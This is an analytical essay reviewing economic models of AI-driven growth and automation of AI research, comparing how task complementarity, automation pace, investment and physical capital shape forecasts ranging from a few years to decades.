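METR published a deliberately simple model of AI timelines in February 2026 that takes complementarity between tasks to its limit, σ = 0. People do only the tasks AI can't do, and AI is never the bottleneck on the others. If AI can do a fraction f of tasks, people can concentrate on the rest and get through 1/(1 − f) times as much work. Research effort is

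(people ÷ (1 − f))^a × (computing power)^c

Tasks cannot substitute for each other, but labour and computing power can, with an elasticity of 1. The fraction f follows an S-curve as computing power and algorithms improve, approaching 100 percent without reaching it.

Even with these restrictions, the median forecast is that AI will do 99 percent of AI research and development in 2032. In most simulations, research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times its starting level by 2035. Yet at the middle of the model's ranges, the exponent a is only about 0.2, so a hundredfold increase in the amount of work researchers can do raises research output just 2.6-fold. Growth in computing power raises output far more, roughly a hundredfold by 2035, because the model assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and that this growth slows only gradually afterwards. If spending on chips levels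 off in 2028, as the banks expect, much of the forecast speed-up would come later.

The loop in METR's model also cannot sustain itself. If the numbers of people and chips stopped growing, then even under the most favourable values the model allows, each doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by about 17 percent, but the next improvement of the same proportion would take 23 percent more effort, so progress would slow. Progress in a model can therefore be very fast without an explosion, even when human tasks remain a permanent bottleneck, provided that computing power keeps growing and AI keeps taking over tasks.

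The write-up defends the elasticity of 1 between labour and computing partly on the grounds that, in the extreme case, an unlimited workforce could carry out a training run by hand. A more practical defence is that the ratio of labour to computing changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period, too little for the exact elasticity to matter much. The table for research labour supports this second defence for values between about 0.8 and 1, but not for 0.5 or below.

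### What AI companies report

Cunningham and colleagues compare their condition for accelerating progress with what AI companies have disclosed. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and put r at about 1. At that value, the loop sustains itself if one extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15 percent.

Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that AI had made them about four times as productive. The index had risen about 16 points since early 2025, when AI gave little or no measurable help, so their estimate implies a productivity gain of 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold. A METR survey of technical workers found smaller gains, of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2 to 4 percent per point.

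Even these percentages are probably too high, because they describe only people's productivity, and research also needs computing power. If labour is a third of research input and σ is 1, a fourfold gain in people's productivity speeds up research only 1.6-fold, or 3 percent per point. But the gain per point appears to be rising, so an average since 2025 understates the current figure. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

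AI helps with some research tasks much more than others. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Differences like these create bottlenecks. But because researchers choose which tasks to hand over, the success rate doesn't measure the share of all research that AI can do. It also doesn't measure how much a failure delays a project.

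Spending provides more evidence about complementarity. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. By November, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. If AI could do only a fixed set of tasks, and those tasks were gross complements to the rest, AI's share of the budget would fall as it got cheaper. The rise suggests that AI is taking over new tasks or that σ is above 1. We can't tell which from the spending alone, and some of the growth may simply be experimentation with new tools.

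Anthropic has come closest to measuring the share of research that AI does. According to Tadepalli, it divided its model research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated each one. In results published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. If that 26 percent took people no time and they did everything else at their old speed, they would get through at most 1.35 times as much work. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, so either most of that gain must come from AI's help with tasks that people still lead, or the staff must have overestimated it.

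For the feedback loop, the speed at which the share of work led by people falls matters more than its level. That share fell by about a quarter in six months. With research staff growing about 2.4-fold a year and σ at 0.61, Tadepalli's condition requires a fall of about 16 percent over that period. But part of the fall came from larger training runs. If algorithms account for 46 percent of it, as they do for time horizons, better algorithms alone produced a fall of 12 or 13 percent, slightly less than the condition requires. Because Claude still works under supervision, even that smaller figure may overstate how many tasks no longer need people.

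Google DeepMind's experience fits strong complementarity better. In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* that the company had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. DeepMind's index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

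A steady rate of progress is weaker evidence against a speed-up than it seems, since progress might have slowed without AI's help as ideas became harder to find. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. An executive's judgement without a measured effect does not overturn the October finding, but the situation may have changed since then as newer models came into use.

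None of these reports separates thinking from computing power. *TasteVal*, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, comes closer. They gave eight open-ended AI research tasks to AI models and 24 recruited experts. The models designed experiments, the same coding agent always ran them, and the models drew conclusions from the results. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing as the best human attempt on each task, and efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

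On these tasks, better judgement had the same effect as 2.3 times as many chips. This supports the objection to a σ near zero by showing that the number of experiments a problem requires depends on who chooses them. If the trend continued for another year, a model would need a sixteenth of the computing that Opus 5.5 needs to get the same results. The trend could not continue for ever, since even a perfect researcher has to run some experiments. Eight tasks are too few to tell how far the leading companies are from that limit, or whether the advantage would hold in experiments that use a large part of a company's chips for weeks.

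## What models with both features predict

AI research is only one part of the feedback between AI and growth. Larger economic models also include the production of goods and the investment that pays for chips, while people still do the work AI cannot. These models' predictions for the growth transition range from a few years to most of a century.

### From computing power to automated work

Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model combines a forecast of AI capabilities with a task model of the economy. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three CES functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, human labour and computing power, and includes tasks of which AI can do a growing share. Output pays for chips and research, research makes chips and software more efficient, and larger training runs let AI do more tasks. Once investors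 notice how much AI is worth, they spend more on it.

Davidson ran the model many times with different parameter values. In the median run, 3.6 years pass between AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks (weighted by their share of output in 2020) and AI that could do all of them. The median date for the second milestone is 2045.

The 3.6-year figure measures what AI could do, not how long an economic transition would take. Firms may take years to adopt what already works, and physical work adds further time. The elasticity of substitution σ therefore affects the figure only indirectly, by changing how much partial automation speeds up research and how much money it brings in.

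In the task model, if AI does 20 percent of research tasks and people concentrate on the rest, research labour can become at most 1.6 times as effective at σ = 0.5 and 1.3 times at σ = 0.1. At 90 percent automation, the limits are 100 times and 13 times. This suggests that complementarity has little effect on when the 3.6 years begin and a larger effect on how quickly they end.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) covers the same chain in three modules. The first turns investment into effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. In the second, training compute determines which tasks AI can do, and the compute used to run AI determines how many digital workers do them. The third combines the digital workers' labour with human labour, capital and, optionally, a fixed resource such as land. Users can change the strength of complementarity and many other settings in an interactive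 version, so the predicted timing depends on their choices.

Two assumptions in GATE affect the speed of the transition regardless of the elasticity. A single planner makes all investment decisions and, in the basic version, knows in advance how AI will improve. This planner will build chip factories years before they pay off, which real investors might not do. An optional add-on makes the planner uncertain, and Epoch AI expects this to lower investment and slow automation.

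The other assumption is whether the workers AI displaces all move to the remaining tasks or all leave the labour force. When AI does 90 percent of tasks, the task model's ceiling on output is ten times as high if they move as if they leave, while raising σ from 0.2 to 0.5 makes it 5.6 times as high. Forecasters who debate σ but ignore where displaced workers go may therefore be neglecting the larger effect.

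### AI as a tool or as an agent

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares two extreme cases. In the Tool World, AI makes workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them. In the Agent World, AI can replace both and copy itself. This is close to comparing growth with and without complementarity, because the number of people limits growth only in the Tool World.

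In simulations from 2025 to 2045, Agent World grows an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster (median 2.6). Sytsma reports that its economy ends up three to four times as large on average. A minority of simulations with explosive growth raises that average. A constant gap of 3.8 points would make Agent World only about twice as large after 20 years, and the median gap about 1.7 times as large.

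Removing the need for people is therefore not enough for a growth explosion by 2045. The simulation results depend most on how much computing power one AI agent requires and how much the economy invests in computing. In about 2 percent of simulations, Tool World grows faster than Agent World because agents are inefficient and computing power is scarce. Where agents make up at least 90 percent of the research workforce, Agent World's growth rate in 2045 is at least 25 percentage points higher than Tool World's. Partial replacement raises growth far less, much as in the task model, where most of the gain comes from automating the last tasks.

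### What past automation contributed

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Stanford growth economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti start from history instead of computing power. In their model, people and machines are perfect substitutes within each task, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3. In the first half of the paper, they examine how much of past growth came from automation.

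It tries to explain total factor productivity (TFP), the output growth that remains after accounting for additional capital and labour. In the model,

TFP growth = g + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

where g is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus other sources of productivity. In US private business from 1950 to 2023, TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year. Capital earned 35 percent of income on average, machines improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than people, and g was about −0.1. Nearly all TFP growth therefore came from machines improving at tasks that they already did.

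The formula has no term for automation because a firm automates a task when a machine costs the same as a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine improves every year and a worker doing the same task would not have.

Jones and Tonetti measure how much automating new tasks contributed to growth. They suppose that firms stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Because tasks are gross complements, the share of spending that goes to machine work shrinks as that work gets cheaper. Capital's share of income falls from 35 percent to almost nothing, instead of rising to 42 percent, and better machines soon affect very little of the economy. At least 87 percent of TFP growth disappears. The loss is smaller in industries where they assume new automation stopped only in 1987, at 20 percent for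 computers and about half for software and retail.

The result depends on an AI-generated estimate of past automation. Nobody had recorded what share of tasks machines did in each decade, so Jones and Tonetti had a ChatGPT research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated them. By that estimate, the automated share in private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate were half as high, the lower bound on machines' advantage over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimate the key "weak link" in their results.

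The result also depends on σ. With the same data, the lost share of TFP growth is at least 57 percent at σ = 0.1. At σ = 0.5 it is at least 134 percent, which means productivity would have fallen. A higher σ implies that automation accounted for more of past growth, and at 0.5 the numbers fit only if people or other sources of productivity got worse by at least 0.9 percent a year. That is hard to believe, so either σ is lower or automation was slower than ChatGPT estimated.

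Jones and Tonetti give two arguments for a low σ. First, measured elasticities between capital and labour are already mostly below 1, and they include the effect of firms automating more tasks when machines get cheaper, so σ between tasks must be lower still. Second, computers' share of income in US private business fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently, even though computing power multiplied. The second argument may be weakening, because the series largely predates the surge in AI spending, and a task model predicts that computers' share will rise if computers start taking over new tasks quickly enough.

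### Two futures from one model

The second half of the paper simulates the future of an economy that spends a constant share of output on research. This research makes both machines and people more productive, but it improves machines much more. As machines improve, firms automate more tasks in both production and research, output rises, and research spending rises with it. Ideas also get harder to find. The simulation uses one-third for the returns to research, r, which is the estimate for the economy as a whole.

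In the first simulation, AI continues the pattern of past automation. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. For 75 years, growth is almost the same whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3 percent of them forever. After that, growth explodes in the first case and falls towards 0.5 percent a year in the second, the rate at which people get better at their tasks.

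The second simulation treats AI as a break with the past. Machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where their advantage over people grew by 9.5 points a year instead of 3.6. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. It becomes infinite shortly before 2060, about 40 years after the simulation starts, unless some essential tasks always need people. Since AI barely shows up in the growth statistics of 2026, the economy is not yet on this path, so the dates are better read as years since the break.

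These numbers have changed from draft to draft, and the March version described here is marked preliminary. In January, Jones and Tonetti put the gain in income by 2060 at 19 percent. Slides from a talk in May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), show growth in the faster simulation reaching 13 percent, compared with 9.6 percent in the March version. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued a newer version, *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), on 23 November.

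### Changing only the elasticity

Whether growth in this model settles down or explodes depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ (phi, though unrelated to the φ in Hanson's model). It measures how strongly the loop from ideas to automation to output and back to research reinforces itself:

Φ = r × (θ_L + θ_K × s/(1 − s))

A 1 percent increase in ideas makes people θ_L percent better at their tasks and machines θ_K percent better at theirs, and s is capital's long-run share of income. θ_L is 0.5 in both simulations, while θ_K is 4.13 in the one based on past automation and 9.96 in the one based on computers. If Φ is below 1, growth settles at Φ/(1 − Φ) times the population growth rate, which is 1 percent a year in the model. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes.

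The elasticity σ enters through s, which is proportional to 1/(1 − σ) and is about 0.36 when σ = 0.3. The table varies σ and holds everything else constant.

| σ between tasks | Φ, past automation | Long-run growth, past automation | Φ, computer industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 2.4% | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 4.2% | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 19% | 2.1 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | explosive | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | explosive | 3.6 |

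In the simulation based on past automation, the dividing line is at σ = 0.32, barely above the value Jones and Tonetti chose. The paper's alternative formula, which uses observed rates of growth and automation, gives the same dividing line. The elasticity therefore determines the economy's long-run outcome if AI resembles past automation, but not if machines everywhere improve like computers, because in that case Φ is above 1 throughout the table.

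The long-run outcome is a poor guide to growth over the next few decades. At σ = 0.3, growth eventually rises to 19 percent a year but is only 2.5 percent by 2075. Just above the threshold for explosive growth, the explosion could be just as slow to arrive.

### What unlimited software would be worth

Jones made the case to a wider audience in *AI and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), published in the Summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. He writes that US growth has been stable at about 2 percent for 150 years, through electricity, antibiotics and the internet. He adds that computers have 100 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, but the people using them are not 100 million times more productive. He thinks it quite possible that AI will break the pattern, but expects weak links to slow the acceleration.

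The simplest illustration asks what would happen if AI did some tasks in unlimited amounts and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is now the share of GDP that goes to those tasks today. It is the task model's ceiling for the case where displaced workers stay idle. The table applies it to software, at 2 percent of GDP, and to two estimates of the share that goes to cognitive labour.

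| Tasks that AI does in unlimited amounts | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | +0.5% | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| Cognitive labour, one-third of GDP | +11% | +19% | +50% | +240% |
| Cognitive labour, half of GDP | +19% | +35% | +100% | +700% |

Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post by the journal's managing editor, reports Jones's result that GDP would rise by only 19 percent if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which makes up half of all inputs. That matches the bottom row at σ = 0.2. At σ = 0.5, a value other modellers often use, the same change would double GDP, so describing the effect as "modest" depends heavily on a low elasticity.

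The 19 percent gain also depends on displaced workers staying idle. Suppose cognitive labour, other labour and capital each earn a third of GDP, and σ is 0.3. If everyone who loses a cognitive job finds other work, the labour available for the remaining human tasks doubles, and GDP rises by 48 percent instead of 19. Over a few decades, the economy would also build more capital. The 19 percent is therefore closer to a lower bound on the effect of automating cognitive work than to a forecast.

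Jones himself is more optimistic about growth than the illustration suggests. According to the Chinese translation on the news site Huxiu, he writes that growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all weak links. He also warns that weak links could bring AI's dangers forward while delaying its benefits. Jones points out that because damaging one link can break a chain, someone could do great harm with an AI system that is superhuman only at software, for instance by hacking the financial system. Jones has been on leave from Stanford since 30 June 2026 as a paid employee of Anthropic, which approached him after he had finished the article.

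### Is the past a good guide?

Dominic Coey thinks Jones and Tonetti's model measures past automation well but will not change the minds of people who expect AI to transform the economy soon. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026), he objects that hardly anything in the model is specific to AI. Research in the model raises productivity on all tasks together, whereas companies would have strong reasons to aim it at the bottlenecks. The model has only one stock of ideas, so AI that improves AI cannot progress faster than technology in general. It also has no digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment in AI and relieve the shortage of human labour.

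Coey also doubts that AI would leave the process of discovery unchanged. If AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work, the difficulty of finding new ideas might grow more slowly, which would raise r. Under the formula for Φ, raising r from 0.33 to just above 0.35 is enough to make growth explosive in the simulation based on past automation. At r = 0.5, Φ would be about 1.4. Estimates of r for AI software are mostly around 1 or higher, so a model with a separate stock of AI ideas might behave very differently.

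Jones and Tonetti assume that a better machine does not help a worker at a task that people still do. Coey suggests that it could, for example if electricians or nurses work faster with AI beside them. In that case, growth would be faster before the last tasks are automated, but workers would also become cheaper relative to machines at those tasks, so firms would replace them later.

Coey wrote this criticism on 11 March, shortly before the version with the computer-industry simulation came out. That simulation addresses part of the criticism by letting machines improve much faster than they have in most of the economy, but it doesn't let research concentrate on bottlenecks or give AI its own feedback loop. Coey acknowledges that such extensions are far easier to propose than to build, so how much each would speed up growth is still unknown.

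Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones speak, disagrees more about robots than about the model's equations. The blogger's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports that the version of the model at the time used σ = 0.2 and that growth in its fastest scenario reached 13 percent by 2040. A lower σ alone would have slowed that scenario, so other assumptions must also have changed. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, based on a forecast that general-purpose robots will be about as capable as a typical worker around 2030. After that, energy and other inputs would limit growth, and the elasticity between human and machine tasks would no longer matter.

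The argument holds if the robots arrive, but the evidence that they will arrive by 2030 is thin. It consists mainly of demonstrations of dexterous robots and a trend in the length of software tks that AI can do, which is extrapolated to physical work. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that will be automated late include rewiring a renovated building and looking after a confused patient at night, which are far from what the software tests and robot demonstrations cover.

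### Three scenarios to 2030

Jones also co-wrote a forecast of much faster change, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which the Anthropic Institute published in September. It models the US economy up to 2030. In the model, AI can take over or assist cognitive work, such as management, sales and office jobs, but not physical work. Displaced workers need time to find jobs elsewhere. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5.

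| Scenario | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Modest change | +1.6% |
| Substantial change | +8.3% |
| Extreme change | +32% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP then grows by 15 percent a year, workers' share of income is 45 percent instead of today's 60, and almost a fifth of cognitive workers are out of a job. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, and other wages are 34 percent higher, as expected if physical work becomes the scarce input. When Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults about AI's abilities and use, the median answers led to roughly the substantial scenario.

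The model takes AI progress as given. Its users specify how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it, how much it raises productivity at each task, how much of its use replaces people, and how many new tasks appear for them. AI also speeds up research in the model, but this raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030 in every scenario, because physical tasks hold research back and new ideas take time to add up. Korinek and colleagues consider this a likely lower bound, since they leave out some of the feedback that makes growth explosive in Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' model. The 15 percent figure therefore results from assuming very rapid automation, and Korinek and colleagues do not estimate how likely it is. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call growth above 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years "extremely unlikely".

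Unusually, the model applies σ = 0.5 even within a task. If a firm reviews some contracts with AI and others without, the two kinds of review are gross complements. Customers would surely treat them as closer substitutes, so the assumption probably makes the model's gains from AI smaller.

For forecasts to 2030, the amount of work that AI takes over matters much more than the exact elasticity, σ. This follows from a simplified version of the model's cost formula. Suppose AI takes over a fifth of all work at a tenth of the cost, the relative price of capital and labour stays the same, and all displaced workers find new jobs. Output then rises by 24 percent at σ = 0.1, 28 percent at σ = 0.3 and 34 percent at σ = 0.5. If AI instead takes over two-fifths of all work, output rises by 90 percent at σ = 0.5.

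### Why some models predict years and others decades

The table compares the models' main results.

| Model | What people hold back | What drives AI progress | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Tasks AI can't yet do, in production and research | Spending on chips and on hardware and software research | 3.6 years from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all (median) |
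| GATE | Tasks AI can't yet do; the user sets σ | A planner's investment in chips and research | Depends on the settings |
| RAND, Agent World | Nothing, once agents are efficient and plentiful | Investment in computing power | Growth 3.8 points a year faster than in Tool World to 2045 (mean) |
| Jones and Tonetti, past automation | Tasks left to people, σ = 0.3 | General research with a fixed share of GDP | 2.5% growth in 2075 |
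| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry | Tasks left to people, σ = 0.3 | The same research, with faster-improving machines | Explosion shortly before 2060 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | Physical work and remaining cognitive work, σ = 0.5 | Assumed in advance | 15% growth in 2030 |

Some of the disagreement arises because the two models measure from different starting points. Davidson's 3.6 years cover only the last stage, which begins when AI can already do a fifth of cognitive work, and his median date for AI that can do all of it is 2045. Jones and Tonetti count from about 2020 to the end of that stage, and growth in their faster simulation explodes less than 15 years after Davidson's date.

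The rest of the gap comes mainly from how fast machines take over the tasks people still do. In the task model, that pace and σ together determine how fast the ceiling on output rises. The table leaves out growth in human labour.

| Pace at which machines take over the remaining human tasks | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% a year (US private business since 1950) | 1.9% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
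| 4% a year (computer industry) | 4.5% | 5.9% | 8.3% |
| Half every five years | 17% | 22% | 32% |
| Half every year | 116% | 169% | 300% |

Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.5 roughly doubles the growth of the ceiling in most rows, while moving from the first row to the last multiplies it by at least 60. Davidson's median run is close to the last row for cognitive tasks, because the share left to people halves four times within 3.6 years, from 80 percent to 5 percent. Jones and Tonetti's simulations start in the first two rows and speed up only gradually.

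With a much higher σ, even the historical pace of automation would cause explosive growth. At σ = 0.9, the ceiling in the first row would rise by almost 19 percent a year. But US output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year with automation at roughly that historical pace, so such a high elasticity doesn't fit the past. Any model that fits past growth and assumes that the pace of automation will change slowly must predict slow growth for decades, whichever pair of values it uses. The low elasticity explains why past automation didn't cause explosive growth, and the assumption of gradual change extends that result into the future.

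In the models that predict rapid automation, AI has its own source of progress. In the Full Takeoff Model and GATE, investors can invest heavily in chips as soon as AI looks profitable, and software improves separately from the rest of technology. In Jones and Tonetti's model, research gets a fixed share of GDP and r is one-third for everything. Even with r at 1, the simpler calculation with a fixed share of GDP put the onset more than 50 years away.

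The pace of automation is therefore the most useful thing to measure, and Anthropic has tried to measure it in its own AI research. If the share of that research led by people kept falling as fast as the company estimated for February to August 2026, it would halve about every 14 months, more than 30 times as fast as in the economy since 1950. But few fields are as well suited to AI, so the figure can't be applied to nursing or construction. The forecasts of a few years hold only if most other work is automated at a similar pace, including work that requires robots.

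## Delays that do not come from human labour

Suppose that tomorrow AI systems and robots could do every job at least as well as the people who do it now. Nothing would depend on human labour any more, but the economy would still have today's power stations, chip factories, business habits and laws. Any delay that remained would have a cause other than complementarity between people and AI.

Robots would shorten some delays without eliminating them. A power station takes years to build partly because skilled crews are scarce, a shortage robots would ease, and partly because factories must first make its turbines and transformers.

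### AI workers as an investment

An economy can't buy more people, but it can buy more AI labour. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, show that this alone could make growth explosive, which they define as world output rising at least 30 percent above its previous peak in a year. Their simplest model has no technical progress:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

The economy saves a fraction s of its output and spends it on AI workers (L) and ordinary capital (K). More output pays for more of both, so growth doesn't fade as it would if labour were fixed. It exceeds 30 percent a year if

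cost of one AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

The cost is what a firm pays for enough computing to match one average human worker. At a saving rate of 20 percent, the threshold for this cost is about $15,000. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that AI software becomes as efficient as the human brain, which they take to perform 10^15 operations per second. From the hardware prices of the time, they estimate that this much computing cost about $15,000, almost exactly the threshold.

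The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Restrepo's lowest figure for the brain is 10^16 operations per second, which would put the cost at $150,000. The table shows long-run growth at a saving rate of 20 percent. The middle column uses Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, which leaves out depreciation. The last column assumes that AI hardware loses 20 percent of its value a year and other capital 5 percent.

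| Cost of one AI worker | Growth without depreciation | Growth with depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 6% | none |
| $50,000 | 13% | about zero |
| $15,000 | 30% | 15% |
| $5,000 | 65% | 50% |

Depreciation therefore matters a lot near the threshold. But Erdil and Besiroglu also hold hardware prices constant, which is too pessimistic. If prices halve every two years, as in Hanson's main model, the cost of an AI worker falls tenfold in less than seven years. An error in the cost estimate would then change the date of explosive growth by years rather than decades.

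Erdil and Besiroglu find that the result survives delays in investment with only a minor reduction in growth, but "minor" understates the effect. If money takes two years on average to become working AI systems and equipment, growth in the same model is 21 percent instead of 30, before depreciation, which is still many times the normal rate.

The investment also needs funding. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) defines "breakaway" as the point where capital and artificial labour generate enough saving to pay for further automation. The AI industry doesn't yet finance its own expansion in this way. The Bank for International Settlements reports in *Progress and peril* (2026) that the largest cloud companies' AI spending is outpacing their earnings, and that some are borrowing to cover the difference.

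### How fast factories and power stations could multiply

Erdil and Besiroglu treat ordinary capital as a single quantity, although different kinds of capital aren't interchangeable. A house can't generate electricity, for example. A 2026 analysis of the US economy instead tracks 71 industries and what each buys from the others. It assumes that robots and AI replace all workers, that every industry keeps its present techniques, and that a planner directs investment towards the fastest possible growth. In the long run, the modelled economy doubles every 1.3 years, or about once a year if equipment runs around the clock.

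It can't start at that pace, because the United States produces mostly consumer goods and services and too little machinery and metal. Output of machinery and metals could double within months. Of the industries that matter most for growth, energy would take the longest to double, because it is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. The table shows how many years after full automation energy output would double and quadruple.

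| Assumptions | Twice today's energy | Four times |
|---|---|---|
| Present operating hours, new plants work immediately | 4.3 years | 6.2 years |
| Round-the-clock operation, new plants work immediately | 2.4 years | 3.8 years |
| Round-the-clock operation, half-year construction lag, 50% of output saved | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| Round-the-clock operation, one-year construction lag, 30% of output saved | 6.7 years | more than 10 years |

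The delay depends only weakly on how much investors commit at the start. In a simpler version of the model, they divert part of GDP into robot-run factories that build more robots and factories. If they divert 13 percent of GDP, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, total output doubles after about five years. If they divert only 0.1 percent, it doubles after about 12 years, because the new factories soon grow from their own output.

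Construction time matters more. According to the analysis, an average lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years is plausible once robots build day and night, but most factories now take one to two years to build. Each additional year of lag delays the first doubling by about three years, so with a two-year lag the doubling would come roughly nine years after full automation.

Current shortages suggest that the early lags could be long. According to BIS, gas turbine makers have order backlogs of three to five years, and the AI build-out is running short of electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment. New turbine factories would shorten the backlogs, but they also take time to build, and companies will build them only if they expect the demand to last.

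The need to build physical capital would add several years to the transition if energy use had to rise in step with output. In the baseline with perfect substitutes, output grows about elevenfold in the 6.6 years between the onset and the 90 percent mark. Energy output in the industrial analysis only quadruples over the same period, assuming a half-year construction lag and half of output saved. Longer construction lags would delay the transition further.

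The comparison is rough. Output could grow faster than energy use if much of the growth came from software, and techniques would surely improve. But the planner faces no permit delays and never builds the wrong factory. Physical capital also limits the final growth rate. In the baseline, tripling AI labour every year eventually triples output every year, but factories that can only double in a year couldn't keep up.

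### The case against double-digit growth

Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to keep improving very fast, but they doubt that GDP will grow as fast. For the next 10 to 15 years, they consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a year a more reasonable baseline than 10 percent or more, though they don't call it a forecast. They suggest first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then choosing a growth rate. Growth of 4.7 percent a year would double income in that time, and growth of 16.6 percent would raise it tenfold.

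Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold at the same time. The table sorts the ways each assumption could fail by whether the problem would remain if AI could replace every worker.

| Assumption | Could fail because people are still needed | Could fail for other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Fast automation across the whole economy | AI can't do some jobs | Firms adopt it slowly, or regulators restrict it |
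| High spending on the things AI automates | Messy jobs, and services that customers want from a person | Scarce physical inputs |
| Buyers for the output, and firms willing to invest | – | People who lose their wages spend less |
| No AI-driven cyber incidents that destroy economic value | – | Attackers use AI |
| Explosive technical progress from automated research | Research still needs human judgement | Experiments need computing power |

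Complementarity makes the assumption about spending harder to satisfy. If the output of automated industries grows by 30 percent a year and all other output grows by 2 percent, GDP grows by at least 10 percent a year only while automated industries receive at least 29 percent of spending. If their products are poor substitutes for other goods and services, their share of spending falls as those products become cheaper.

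The best reply is that the share takes time to fall. In the earlier example where machines can do 90 percent of tasks, growth is still 12 percent in the sixth year. But this reply works only if automation reaches most of the economy quickly. That is Moll and Imas's first assumption, and it depends on evidence from outside growth theory.

The assumption about research seems unnecessary for rapid growth. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth exceeds 30 percent without technical progress. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent in 2030, although automated research contributes very little by then.

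Slow adoption is probably the most important cause of delay unrelated to human labour. Its effect depends on how much adoption time varies across industries. If every industry needed five years to adopt AI that already works, the transition's onset, midpoint and 90 percent mark would all come five years later, but its length would not change. If some industries adopted immediately and others after ten years, the transition could take up to ten years longer, assuming each industry's share of spending stays constant.

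Erdil and Besiroglu reply that regulation could prevent explosive growth only with lasting coordination between countries, because any country that dropped the restrictions would gain a lot and the cost of building AI keeps falling. This is a good argument that regulation can't block explosive growth permanently, but a weaker argument that it can't delay it, because a country can keep AI out of its hospitals for a decade without other countries' agreement.

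Cyber incidents could destroy wealth, but they would hold growth down for years only if the damage kept increasing as a share of the economy. An attack that destroys 5 percent of output lowers growth once, and the recovery then raises it.

Moll has also bet against explosive growth. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that, by the end of 2033, US real GDP per person will rise within a year to at least 15 percent above its previous peak. Moll and one other person staked $240,000 against them. At those odds, the bet favours MacAskill's side if the probability of such a rise is above 20 percent and Moll's side if it is below.

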